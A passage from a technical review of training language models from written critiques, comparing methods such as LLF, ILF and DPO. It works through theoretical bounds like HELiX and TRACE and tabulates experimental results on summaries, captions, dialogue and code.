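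A fixed hint, such as "Add more detail and check your answer against the picture," would have been another useful control. Annotators scored every response partly on how much useful information it contained, so the feedback may often have asked for more detail. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and Ji and colleagues don't report the lengths of the answers before and after feedback. If answers written with a fixed hint won nearly as often, the feedback model's specific comments would explain less of the improvement.

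### Which models wrote the training pairs

LLF's pairs begin as on-policy data, whereas most of the comparison labels cover responses from several models. The responses to questions about images came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 Vision, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and those for video and audio came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Qwen model that Ji and colleagues went on to train. LLF might therefore do better because DPO learns more from a model's own answers, even without critiques.

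Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this could happen because DPO barely learns preferred answers that the initial model would almost never write. Suppose an expert's answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of about 10%. If training makes each token 1.65 times more likely, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of about e^50. With β at 0.1, the answer's implicit reward is 5. If the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed, the weight of the pair in the DPO update falls from 0.5 to below 0.01, and learning nearly stops. But each token still has a probability of only about 16.5%, so the model will practically never write the answer.

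Yang and colleagues checked 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and found that ordinary DPO had hardly changed the model's probability of writing them. They fixed this by fine-tuning the model on the revised answers and reference answers before DPO. On AMBER, a test of whether image descriptions invent things, 11.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers contained hallucinations after both steps, compared with 22.6% without the fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate from 34.7% to 23.2%, so the result combines the benefits of on-policy data and extra fine-tuning.

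Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They sampled five answers per prompt from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a classifier marked each answer as hallucinated or not. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a non-hallucinated answer to a hallucinated one. In a second version, they kept the prompts, the rejected answers and the loss but replaced each preferred answer with the dataset's reference answer. Neither version used a critique.

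| Measure | Before this round of training | Preferred answers from the dataset | Preferred answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions with invented objects | 48.67% | 24.33% | 13.67% |
| MMHal-Bench score, from 0 to 6 | 2.53 | 2.40 | 2.86 |

Training on the model's own answers improved its results on invented objects 1.4 times as much as training on the reference answers. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to questions about images, the model got better when trained on its own answers and slightly worse when trained on the reference answers. LLF's results are similar, with a moderate advantage in most cases and harm from the ordinary data in a few. Yu and colleagues got their results without any written feedback, using a model that Ji and colleagues also used, so on-policy data could plausibly account for a good part of LLF's advantage with DPO.

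But on-policy data isn't always better. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared DPO on a model's own answers with DPO on answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B. The stronger model's answers gave better results for Mistral-Base, which had no instruction training. The models' own answers worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which are instruction-tuned. The LLaVA and Qwen models in the LLF experiments are also instruction-tuned, so this finding makes the on-policy explanation more plausible for them. It applies less clearly to Chameleon-7B, a base model that the Peking group had to fine-tune to restore its ability to generate images.

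The LLF results for answers that mix text and images help test the explanation, because every response in the comparison data came from Chameleon-7B, so LLF had little or no on-policy advantage. LLF still did better, with gains of 0.07 against 0.02 for DPO, and a gain of 0.15 against a loss of 0.28 for PPO. The PPO result is evidence that LLF's pairs have some other advantage, but the DPO difference is too small to add much.

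The other test is PPO, which keeps training on the policy's own new responses, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out. If off-policy answers were DPO's main problem with comparison labels, LLF's lead should shrink under PPO. Its median ratio does fall, from 2.8 under DPO to 1.6 under PPO. But on questions about images, its lead in points is almost the same under both algorithms, and the ratio falls mainly because ordinary PPO works better than ordinary DPO. This is evidence against on-policy data explaining all of LLF's lead. However, PPO is only a partial control, because the reward model is still trained on either the mixed comparison data or LLF's pairs, and a reward model trained on the policy's own answers may score new ones more accurately.

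### AI judges and a better control

OpenAI's models grade the answers in five of the seven benchmarks. The other two, ImageReward and HPS v2, use scoring models trained on many human comparisons between images. LLF beat comparison labels on both, with ratios between 1.2 and 2.3, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on using language models as judges.

The ablation is more vulnerable because its two AI judges had also helped to annotate the dataset, so a feedback model could have learned to steer answers towards a judge's preferences. Using human judges who didn't know which answer was which would remove this problem.

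One further experiment would settle most of the uncertainty about the training pairs. Researchers could take the same prompts and model and train on equal numbers of pairs from three sources:

- two unaided answers by the model, with an annotator choosing the better one;
- an unaided answer and a revision based on feedback, with the revision always preferred, as in LLF;
- an unaided answer and a revision based on feedback, with an annotator choosing the better one.

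If LLF still beat pairs of unaided answers, its advantage could not come from on-policy data alone. If having an annotator choose between each answer and its revision worked even better, LLF would be losing some of its gains by assuming that every revision is an improvement. Repeating the LLF version with a feedback model trained only on human comments would show how much LLF depends on stronger AI models.

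Research by other groups is relevant to the general idea but does not repeat these experiments. Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2024), in *DRESS*, had already used feedback written by language models to train a model that handles images and text. Yu (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, compared several types of AI feedback on question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Critiques worked best on tasks with low uncertainty, and preference labels on tasks with high uncertainty. This seems at odds with the Peking group's argument that written feedback helps most where a simple comparison leaves people unsure. They may both be right, because disagreement between annotators is only one kind of uncertainty, but Yu's result is a reason to test LLF separately on tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

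## How much a critique can teach in theory

Suppose one of 1,024 descriptions of a user's preferences is correct and a learner has to find out which. An error-free comparison label can at best halve the number of remaining descriptions. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the learner needs at least 10 labels.

Mistakes raise this minimum sharply. If each label is right with probability p, the most information it can carry is

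1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits

At p = 0.7 this is about 0.12 bits, so the minimum rises to about 84 labels. For the Reddit summaries, annotators agreed 72% of the time. If one summary in each pair really was better and the annotators made mistakes independently, p would be about 0.83, which gives 0.35 bits per label and a minimum of about 29 labels. Labels on real pairs give less information than this, because the pairs rarely split the remaining descriptions evenly. When 90% of the descriptions predict the same winner, even an error-free label gives only 0.47 bits on average.

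A written comment can take far more than two values. If there were 1,024 possible descriptions of a user's preferences, a critic with a distinct remark for each could identify the right one in a single comment. Ordinary comments carry much less information than the number of possible wordings suggests, since different wordings can mean the same thing, as with "You left out the deadline" and "The deadline is missing." A learner also gains nothing from a comment it cannot connect to the user's preferences. The useful measure is therefore how many possibilities a comment lets a particular learner rule out.

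### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options C, which a person makes with some regard to reward. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. Here r is the person's reward function, ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c refers to, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two responses as the options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For language, the options are all the remarks that the person could have made. "Do not go over the water" refers to every route that avoids the water, and the average reward of those routes takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

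On this view, a comment can teach more than a label because the critic chose it over many other remarks, whereas a comparison rejects only one alternative. But nobody observes which remarks the critic considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward. For example, it might treat an annotator's silence about tone as approval when the annotator never thought of commenting on tone.

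Richer feedback may also lose its advantage over comparisons as data accumulates. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) found that demonstrations narrow down the possible reward functions more when examples are few, but that comparisons do so more when data is unlimited, because comparisons can determine the ranking of all possible behaviours.

### A hidden reward and visible words

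Luo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning originally reduced feedback to numbers because its algorithms could use nothing else. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, keep the number but hide it from the learner. In each round the learner takes an action, such as giving an answer, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 that it never sees. It sees only written feedback. Its regret is the total gap, over all rounds, between the best possible reward and the reward it earned. (Xu and colleagues abbreviate this general problem as LLF, but it is separate from the Peking University method.)

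A hypothesis, written η, is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. A verifier checks a hypothesis against the feedback o on an action a and returns a penalty ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1. A penalty of zero means only that the feedback does not contradict the hypothesis. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test, which can reveal a bug in a program but cannot prove the program correct.

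In one example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner bets on heads, and the feedback is "match". This rules out 0, whereas "miss" would have ruled out none of the three. A comment that the coin seems tail-heavy could also rule out 0.5, if the verifier can interpret "tail-heavy".

The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. The learner knows the reward mapping. Given any hypothesis, it can work out the reward of any action. The true hypothesis must also be among those it considers.
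2. The learner has a usable verifier.
3. The feedback is unbiased. For every action, the true hypothesis has the lowest expected penalty, so individual comments can be wrong as long as they do not favour a false hypothesis on average.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. A learner tries actions one at a time and receives feedback on each. It can still learn something about reward from a new action if two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback but disagree about that action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which this is true of every action when the learner tries it. A low dimension means that the learner can find out a lot about reward from a little feedback.

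Formally, an action a depends on earlier actions a1, …, an at tolerance ε if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η′,

Σ ( E[ℓ(ai, o, η)] − ℓmin(ai) ) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

The expectation is over the feedback o that action ai would receive if η′ were true, and ℓmin(ai) is the lowest expected penalty any hypothesis could have on that feedback. The condition on the left means that η fits the feedback from η′ almost as well as possible. The transfer eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some tolerance of at least ε, no action depends on those before it.

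The older eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses differences in reward on both sides. Xu and colleagues prove that the new dimension, with suitable scaling, never exceeds the old one if the verifier can separate hypotheses at least as well as their rewards would. Learning from a comment that includes the verdict is then no harder than learning from the verdict alone. They say that comparison labels do not meet this condition, so their theorem compares written feedback only with scalar rewards.

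### Ten options at each of five steps

Their example of a hidden solution with L reasoning steps and S options for each step shows the possible gain most clearly. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With five steps and 10 options for each, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The second column below, calculated separately, shows the average information in the feedback on a first guess if all solutions are equally likely.

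| Feedback | Bits from the first guess | Dimension grows as | With S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | 0.0002 | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | 0.5 | S × L | 50 |
| Position and correction of the first error | 3.7 | L | 5 |
| The full solution | 16.6 | constant | 1 |

With the reward alone, a failed attempt rules out one solution in 100,000, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them.

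If the critic gives the position of the first error, the learner can work on one step at a time. An error at step 3 confirms steps 1 and 2 and rules out the option tried at step 3. The learner keeps the first two steps and changes the third, so it tries at most 10 options at each of five steps. (The exact bound in the proof is 51, which includes the correct solution.)

A correction gives the right option for a step, so the number of alternatives no longer matters. Each correction settles at least one of the five steps, so five corrections are enough. A single demonstration gives the right option for all five steps.

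The position of the first error gives only half a bit of information at the start, because the first step of a random guess is wrong nine times in ten. A comparison label that is always correct can give twice as much. The position still cuts the number of guesses from 100,000 to 50, because it lets the learner solve each step separately.

A good comparison label could do this too. Suppose an annotator always preferred the solution that stayed correct for longer. A knockout among the 10 options for the first step would find the right one in nine comparisons, and the whole solution would take 45. The exponential gap in the table is therefore between critiques and an all-or-nothing reward. Corrections have a smaller advantage over careful comparison labels, because finding the solution would take 5 corrections instead of 45 comparisons. Corrections would still be worthwhile if each took three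 times as long as a comparison, as comments on summaries did. To make such comparisons, the annotator would also have to find the first error in both solutions, and writing it down would take little extra effort.

### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, repeats three steps:

1. Keep the hypotheses whose average penalty on all feedback so far is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
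3. Otherwise, find the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis assigns to any action, and take that action.

The optimism in the third step makes the learner explore. Either the action earns a high reward or the feedback helps to rule out the hypothesis behind it. After T rounds, the regret is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches zero, although it takes 16 times as many rounds to halve the bound on that average. Reducing d from 100,000 to 5 makes the bound about 141 times smaller if nothing else changes.

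The dimension d can also overstate how hard a problem is. If the feedback names the best action but contains no information about the rewards of the others, d can be infinite even though one comment is enough to solve the problem. HELiX's second step handles this case.

In a practical version, Xu and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose three hypotheses and score actions under each. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this earned more reward than asking for a single hypothesis and action, but used about four times as many tokens. The feedback was hits, misses and revealed squares, which are much easier to interpret than an annotator's opinion of an essay.

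### Critics who are vague, wrong or selective

The first assumption is less likely to hold when a real critic's wishes involve trade-offs. A critic who asks for a warmer reply does not specify how much brevity to give up for warmth, so even a learner that understands the request may score responses wrongly. Xu and colleagues show that errors of up to δ in the reward mapping add a term of order δT to the regret bound. If δ is 0.05, the learner can lose as much as 0.1 per round during exploration, and further feedback does not remove this loss.

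Vague comments are a problem for the verifier because a comment like "This feels off" rules out almost no hypotheses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that language conveys a lot of information per evaluation, but that imprecise speech and cultural differences in usage make it hard to infer a reward from it.

Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, measure how much it helps when a critic names the fault. Their algorithm, TRACE, looks for a user's K true requirements among H candidates. If the feedback shows only that a guess is wrong, the number of candidates to test grows roughly with H. If it names a missing requirement with probability p, the number grows roughly with K/p. With 60 candidates, three true requirements and p at 0.5, H is 60 and K/p is 6. This guarantee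 assumes that the learner never extracts a false requirement and that every wrong candidate conflicts with what the user wants. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 60 candidates and three requirements, TRACE succeeded 74% of the time without named faults and 99% with them, and the average number of candidates tested fell from 51 to 18.

In the tests, TRACE's success also depended heavily on the verifier. In a film recommendation task without named faults, it found an acceptable list at some point in 57% of runs when fixed rules detected contradictions, but in only 21% when a language model detected them.

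Unbiasedness fails when critics share a mistake. If annotators praise long answers regardless of quality, the hypothesis that users want long answers will have the lowest average penalty, and more comments will reinforce the error. Comparison labels have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues allow for a true hypothesis whose expected penalty exceeds the minimum by up to Δ, and this adds regret of order √Δ per round. Reducing Δ to a quarter of its value therefore only halves the added regret.

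A learner can protect itself against some wrong comments by testing them. TRACE adopts a requirement only if several outputs that satisfy it draw no contradiction. In the film task, Li and colleagues replaced named requirements with wrong ones half of the time. TRACE still succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the best method that adopted requirements immediately. But the rules for detecting contradictions remained reliable in this test, and a critic who also approved bad outputs would be much harder to guard against.

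Selective critics are a subtler problem, because everything they write may be true. Suppose the learner has wrongly concluded that a user wants a comedy. If the user only adds, "I also wanted something from the 1990s," the mistake goes uncorrected. The guarantees for TRACE exclude this case by assuming that the critic will sometimes directly contradict a bad guess.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tried treating silence as evidence. In their game, a teacher sent messages to a learner who collected coloured shapes without seeing their values. The basic model fits

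sentiment = f · w + noise

where f records the features that a message refers to and w holds the values that the teacher gives them. "I think Yellow is bad" lowers the value of yellow, while "Good job" raises the value of whatever the learner has just collected. A second version also lowered the value of features that the teacher did not mention and treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise. With live teachers it achieved 42.8% of the maximum score, compared with 34.7% for the basic model and 44.3% for human learners, who could also see their scores. Silence is informative in a game with three colours and three shapes. A comment on an essay leaves most of the essay's qualities unmentioned, often just because the annotator has limited time.

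Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, modelled how people select what to mention. Each speaker had hidden preferences θ over eight features of flights and described the best of three flights. The model assumes that speakers choose an utterance u partly to identify the flight and partly to describe their preferences:

P(u | θ) = α P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ)

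A speaker who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the most expensive shows that they care about the airline, but not that they prefer high prices. The model chose the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time when it used both the preferences implied by the speaker's wording and the flight the speaker meant (α = 0.5), compared with 57.8% using only the wording and 52.8% using only the flight.

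Lin and colleagues also found that speakers kept mentioning the same prominent features and left the trade-offs between them unclear, whereas the flights they wanted kept providing new information about every feature. Ten comments from one critic may therefore teach much less than ten times what one comment does, and comparison labels can help with trade-offs that people find hard to put into words.

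### Learning in context and training weights

Xu and colleagues' results apply to in-context learning, where a model works on the same problem repeatedly with earlier feedback in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning updates the weights without an explicit list of hypotheses to eliminate, and the model must then apply what it has learned to new prompts. The regret bound does not cover fine-tuning, so it cannot be used to predict how well LLF will work. Song and colleagues offer an early theory of learning through weight updates, in which predicting critiques improves parts of a model's internal representation that a reward hardly affects when the model rarely earns it.

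## Experiments with critiques written by people

Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, trained small question-answering models to predict a teacher's reply to an answer, ten years before Song and colleagues' theory of how predicting critiques can improve a model. He used short stories about people moving between rooms and roughly 96,000 questions about films. Each training example contained a question, an answer that was often wrong and the teacher's reply, such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton."

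Weston's model reads the question and the relevant facts and gives each candidate answer a probability. It then receives the recorded answer and predicts the teacher's reply. Suppose Mary is in the kitchen and the recorded answer is "bedroom". If the model gives "kitchen" a high probability, it can use the mismatch to predict that the reply will probably begin with "No". If it spreads its probability evenly over the rooms, it has little basis for predicting whether the teacher will approve. Predicting replies well therefore requires giving correct answers high probabilities, even when no reward marks an answer as right. After training, Weston removed the layers that predict the reply and used the candidate probabilities to answer new questions.

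He compared this with imitating only the answers that earned a reward. The table shows accuracy on the film questions when half of the recorded answers were right.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Rewards for right answers | Imitating rewarded answers | Predicting the reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it is wrong | Yes | 52% | 48% | 68% |
| Gives a hint | Yes | 51% | 58% | 70% |
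| Gives the right answer | Yes | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| Gives the right answer | No | 22% | 60% | 61% |

Written replies helped most when rewards were rare. When only 1% of the recorded answers were right, models trained to imitate rewarded answers reached 27% accuracy, while models trained to predict replies that contained the right answer reached 58%. But Weston's teacher was a script with six ways of saying yes and six ways of saying no, so the experiment could not show whether models can learn from comments people write.

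Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, used replies from crowdworkers instead of scripted ones. They trained a model on 1,000 film questions with known answers and had it answer 10,000 more. Crowdworkers, who could see the right answers, replied to each attempt in their own words. Training the model to predict these replies gave an accuracy of 35.8%, training it to imitate the correct attempts gave 37.5%, and doing both gave 44.1%. Doing both still gave 43.1% when the model could imitate only the original 1,000 answers, so rewards for the 10,000 new answers added just one point when the written replies were also used. This is a good result for the written replies, because the rewards came from an answer key and had none of the mistakes found in human comparison labels.

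Predicting replies could also be unstable. In simulated rounds of training on the story questions, accuracy reached 100% in the third round and fell to 30% in the fourth. A model that is nearly always right receives too few negative replies and starts to predict the same reply every time. Li and colleagues prevented this by balancing the kinds of reply in the training data.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to open conversation. Its chatbot estimated how satisfied its partner was and, if the estimate was low, apologised and asked what it should have said. It then learned to predict these answers alongside its ordinary training. In the test, the chatbot had to pick the right next line from 20 candidates. Adding 60,000 pieces of feedback raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8% for a chatbot trained on 20,000 ordinary examples, but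 only from 44.7% to 45.8% for one trained on 131,000.

On average, 20,000 pieces of feedback helped about as much as 60,000 examples from conversations that were going well. Hancock and colleagues say this is because each piece of feedback addressed a mistake. However, little of the feedback was critique. In a sample of 200, 53% were ready-made lines such as "my favorite food is pizza", and most of the others suggested or described a better line. The study is therefore better evidence for asking people to correct a model's mistakes than for asking them to explain those mistakes.

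### Comments as rewards for captions

In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, Ling and Fidler (2017) used written comments to compute rewards for a model that captioned images phrase by phrase. Crowdworkers described one mistake at a time, for instance that the animal on the sidewalk was a dog and not a cat, then marked the faulty phrase and corrected it. Ling and Fidler trained a second network on about 3,800 of the annotated captions to compare a new caption with the comment and classify each phrase as correct, wrong or irrelevant to the comment. It was right about 75% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the captioning model received a bonus for correct phrases and a penalty for wrong ones, on top of a score for the whole caption's overlap with reference captions.

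Most of the comments named both the wrong word and its replacement, which made the network's task easier than interpreting a general critique, but the gains were still small. On a weighted sum of overlap measures, a model trained with one human caption per image scored 104.9. Replacing some of those captions with ones that annotators had approved or corrected raised the score to 105.3, and adding the comments raised it to 106.1. With another selection of corrected captions, the comments added 0.5 points instead of 0.8. Ling and Fidler counted each comment as one caption to match the amount of data, but they did not test comments against comparison labels.

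### How ILF trains on a comment

These early systems needed special components to make use of a comment. By 2022 the largest language models could follow written instructions, so researchers could simply ask a model to rewrite its text in light of a comment. ILF relies on this ability. In the 2023 version, Scheurer and colleagues used FeedME, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, for every step except the last:

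1. FeedME summarises a Reddit post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. FeedME receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions.
4. FeedME judges each revision by answering yes or no to five differently worded questions about whether it is an improvement. The revision with the highest average probability of "Yes" wins.
5. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trains on the winning revisions. Its prompt contains the post but neither the first summary nor the comment.

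Researchers can then repeat the process with comments on the new model's summaries. OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune FeedME, so in this experiment the model trained on the revisions was not the one that had made the mistakes.

Scheurer and colleagues derive the last step from an ideal distribution of summaries, in which better ones are more probable:

p*(y|x) ∝ exp(β R(x, y))

Here x is the post, y is a summary, R is its reward, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high rewards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The goal is to make the model's own distribution, π, as similar as possible to p*. Using a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this amounts to minimising

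loss = −Σ p*(y|x) log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible summaries. This is ordinary fine-tuning on summaries drawn from p*. Drawing from p* directly would mean scoring every possible summary, so ILF draws from a more practical distribution, q. A sample from q is the result of the first three steps above, namely a first summary, a comment and a revision. To correct for the difference between the two distributions, each revision gets the weight p*(y|x) / q(y|x). The comment's role in the theory is to bring q closer to p*, since revisions that respond to a good comment should earn higher rewards than first attempts.

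Nobody can calculate q(y|x) either, because it depends on every comment an annotator might have written. ILF treats it as equal for all the revisions of a summary, so their weights depend only on their rewards. If three revisions have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 when β is 1, and the best revision's weight rises to 0.99 when β is 50. ILF lets β go to infinity, so only the best revision, y*, keeps any weight, and the loss is −log π(y*|x).

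The derivation uses FeedME's probability of answering "Yes" as the reward, so it is only as good as FeedME's judgement. Scheurer and colleagues also say that ILF produces a diverse set of good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest reward. Their derivation only weakly supports this claim, because an infinite β concentrates the ideal distribution on the best summary of each post.

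### What the comments added to the revisions

ILF depends on the model being able to revise text in response to a comment, which few models could do at the time. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove up to three specified words from a sentence full of insults and leave the rest unchanged. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion version did so 8.2% of the time, and the smaller ones less than 2%. These were models from 2022, and by 2024 Ji and colleagues were getting useful revisions from models with 7 billion parameters.

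Human evaluators compared each revised summary with the first summary. The pilot, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, included the same comparisons, so the two sets of results are comparable. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each text to the first summary, with ties counted as half a win.

| Text | 2022 pilot | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a comment | 50.3% | 59.4% |
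| Revision with a comment, picked at random | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Revision with a comment, picked by the selection method | 67.0% | 69.1% |
| Summary written by a person | 60.8% | 83.2% |

In 2023, the selected revisions had a win rate 19.1 points above 50%. Simply asking FeedME to improve its summary accounted for 9.4 of those points, adding the comment for 4.5, and selecting among the revisions for 5.2. The comment's contribution is uncertain because each win rate has a standard error of about two points. It may also be larger than 4.5 points, because the selection method could use the comment when it judged the revisions. Selecting the best of five revisions written without comments would have separated these effects.

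The comments had a much clearer effect on what the revisions fixed. Evaluators found that 49.6% of randomly picked revisions addressed the comment's most important point, and selection raised this to 57.4%. When FeedME revised without the comment, the figure was 30.8%. FeedME therefore acted on the comments fairly often, but evaluators did not always prefer the result.

The selection method was a weak point. The revisions it chose beat randomly picked ones 56.0% of the time, compared with 65.0% for always choosing the longest revision and 63.3% for a reward model trained on 5,000 comparison labels. Longer revisions may have been better because most comments asked for missing information, or evaluators may just have preferred length. Selecting revisions with the reward model instead of FeedME would probably have given ILF better training data, but would have required collecting labels as well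 as comments.

### From revisions to a trained model

The main experiment used the comparisons, comments and ideal summaries that 31 annotators produced for 5,000 posts. Evaluators then ranked the trained models' summaries of 698 new posts against summaries written by people.

| Model | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on selected revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
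| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3% |
| FeedME without further training | 22.5% |

Of ILF's 8.8-point lead over FeedME, 4.8 points come from changing the model, since training GPT-3 on FeedME's uncorrected summaries gained that much. The revisions account for the other 4.0. ILF beat training on human summaries by only 2.4 points, and by 0.6 in a second evaluation of the same summaries (win rates of 36.0% and 35.4%), so the two methods are best regarded as tied.

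A tie is still surprising, because evaluators liked the human summaries much better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could imitate the revisions more accurately. Before any training, its average loss was 1.37 on the revisions and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the revisions were closer to what it would have written. This agrees with the evidence that DPO often works better on a model's own answers. Some of ILF's success may therefore come from the familiar style of the revisions rather than from the information in the comments.

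GPT-3 did worse when it was also trained on the comments. When it learned to read a first summary and write both a comment and a revision, its win rate was 26.1%, compared with 36.0% for ILF in the same evaluation. Weston's models had improved by learning to predict comments, but they did not have to write a comment before answering. GPT-3 did, so a bad comment could lead to a bad revision.

The best-known result from this research is that 100 comments were enough to match human summaries. In the pilot, the model trained on 100 revisions won 51.0% of comparisons with Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, while the instruction-tuned model won 35.0%. The 2023 study did not reproduce this advantage. With 100 comments from crowdworkers, ILF won 19.6%, the same as training on uncorrected summaries and slightly less than FeedME without further training.

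The 2023 study used better human summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. That explains why every win rate fell, but not why ILF lost its lead over FeedME. Other differences between the studies could explain the lost lead. The researchers wrote the pilot's comments themselves and made sure to say how the summary should improve, whereas the crowdworkers could comment however they liked. The researchers also judged the pilot's results, on only 100 posts. The pilot's result may also be partly due to chance, because its model beat the one trained on uncorrected summaries in 57% of comparisons, with a standard error of five points. Whatever the cause, the claim that 100 comments are enough should not be taken as a general estimate of sample efficiency.

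Repeating the process did not clearly help either. Scheurer and colleagues collected 100 new comments in each of two further rounds and compared the result with training on 300 revisions from the first round. The model trained round by round won 50.9% of the time. A model trained from the beginning on the revisions from all three rounds won 55.6%, which suggests the later comments were useful but training in stages made the model forget what it had learned earlier. With two rounds, neither approach beat training on the first round alone.

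### Comments on faulty programs

Programs are a better test of written feedback in one respect, because researchers can run them to see whether a revision works. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to short Python exercises, using the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen-Mono. The researchers sampled 30 programs for each exercise and kept the exercises where all 30 failed. For each of these, annotators chose a failed program that looked easy to repair, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and repaired it with as few changes as possible.

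At first, only 2.0% of CodeGen-Mono's revisions based on the comments passed the tests, although this was five times the rate for revisions based on a comment about some other program. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of the model to revise programs, using comments and human repairs for 44 exercises, which raised the success rate to 19%. This copy then revised programs for 128 other exercises, using comments but no human repairs, and solved 78 of them at least once. Chen and colleagues trained the final model on one working revision for each of the 78.

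The table gives results on 100 test exercises. The first column of figures shows the chance that a single program passes all the tests, and the second shows the chance that at least one of 10 does. For an exercise on which 3 of 30 sampled programs pass, the two figures would be 10% and 72%.

| Training data | One program | Ten programs |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions based on human comments (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
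| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Comments and revisions by InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |
| The exercises' official solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Comments and revisions by InstructGPT, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |

ILF improved the single-program rate by 10 points with very little training data. Training on the official solutions, which were just as correct, lowered it. Chen and colleagues found that more of the official solutions than of the revisions were improbable under CodeGen-Mono, so the familiarity of the revisions probably mattered here as it did for summaries. Training on the human repairs, which also stayed close to the model's own programs, came within three points of ILF. With 100 exercises, that difference is too small to show that revisions based on comments are better than repairs.

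ILF needed more human work than the competing model, which used 78 repairs. Chen and colleagues count 122 comments for ILF, 44 for training the reviser and 78 for the successful revisions. But annotators also had to comment on the 50 exercises that the reviser failed to solve, which brings the total to 172 comments, and ILF needed 44 repairs as well. A comment and a repair together took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. There are no separate times for the two tasks, so we can't tell how much faster commenting was.

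The quality of the comments made a large difference. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that replaced the annotators in two of the tests, often approved a broken program or restated the exercise. In a sample of 50, its comments addressed 1.1 bugs on average, compared with 1.8 for human comments. Collecting more of InstructGPT's comments helped only a little. However, the reviser succeeded less often when a comment covered several bugs. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model comments to narrow as models improved.

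### Comments against comparison labels

Only the summary experiment also trained a model on human comparison labels. Scheurer and colleagues used 5,000 of these labels to train a reward model with 13 billion parameters. They then had FeedME write 64 summaries of each test post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-64, leaves FeedME's weights unchanged and often performs about as well as reinforcement learning. The table shows the results of the second evaluation. The hours are estimated from the annotators' average times for each task.

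| Method | Human work | Estimated hours | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 5,000 summaries | 272 | 35.4% |
| ILF | 5,000 comments | 253 | 36.0% |
| Best-of-64 from FeedME | 5,000 comparisons | 85 | 45.1% |
| Best-of-64 from the ILF model | 5,000 comments and 5,000 comparisons | 339 | 50.8% |

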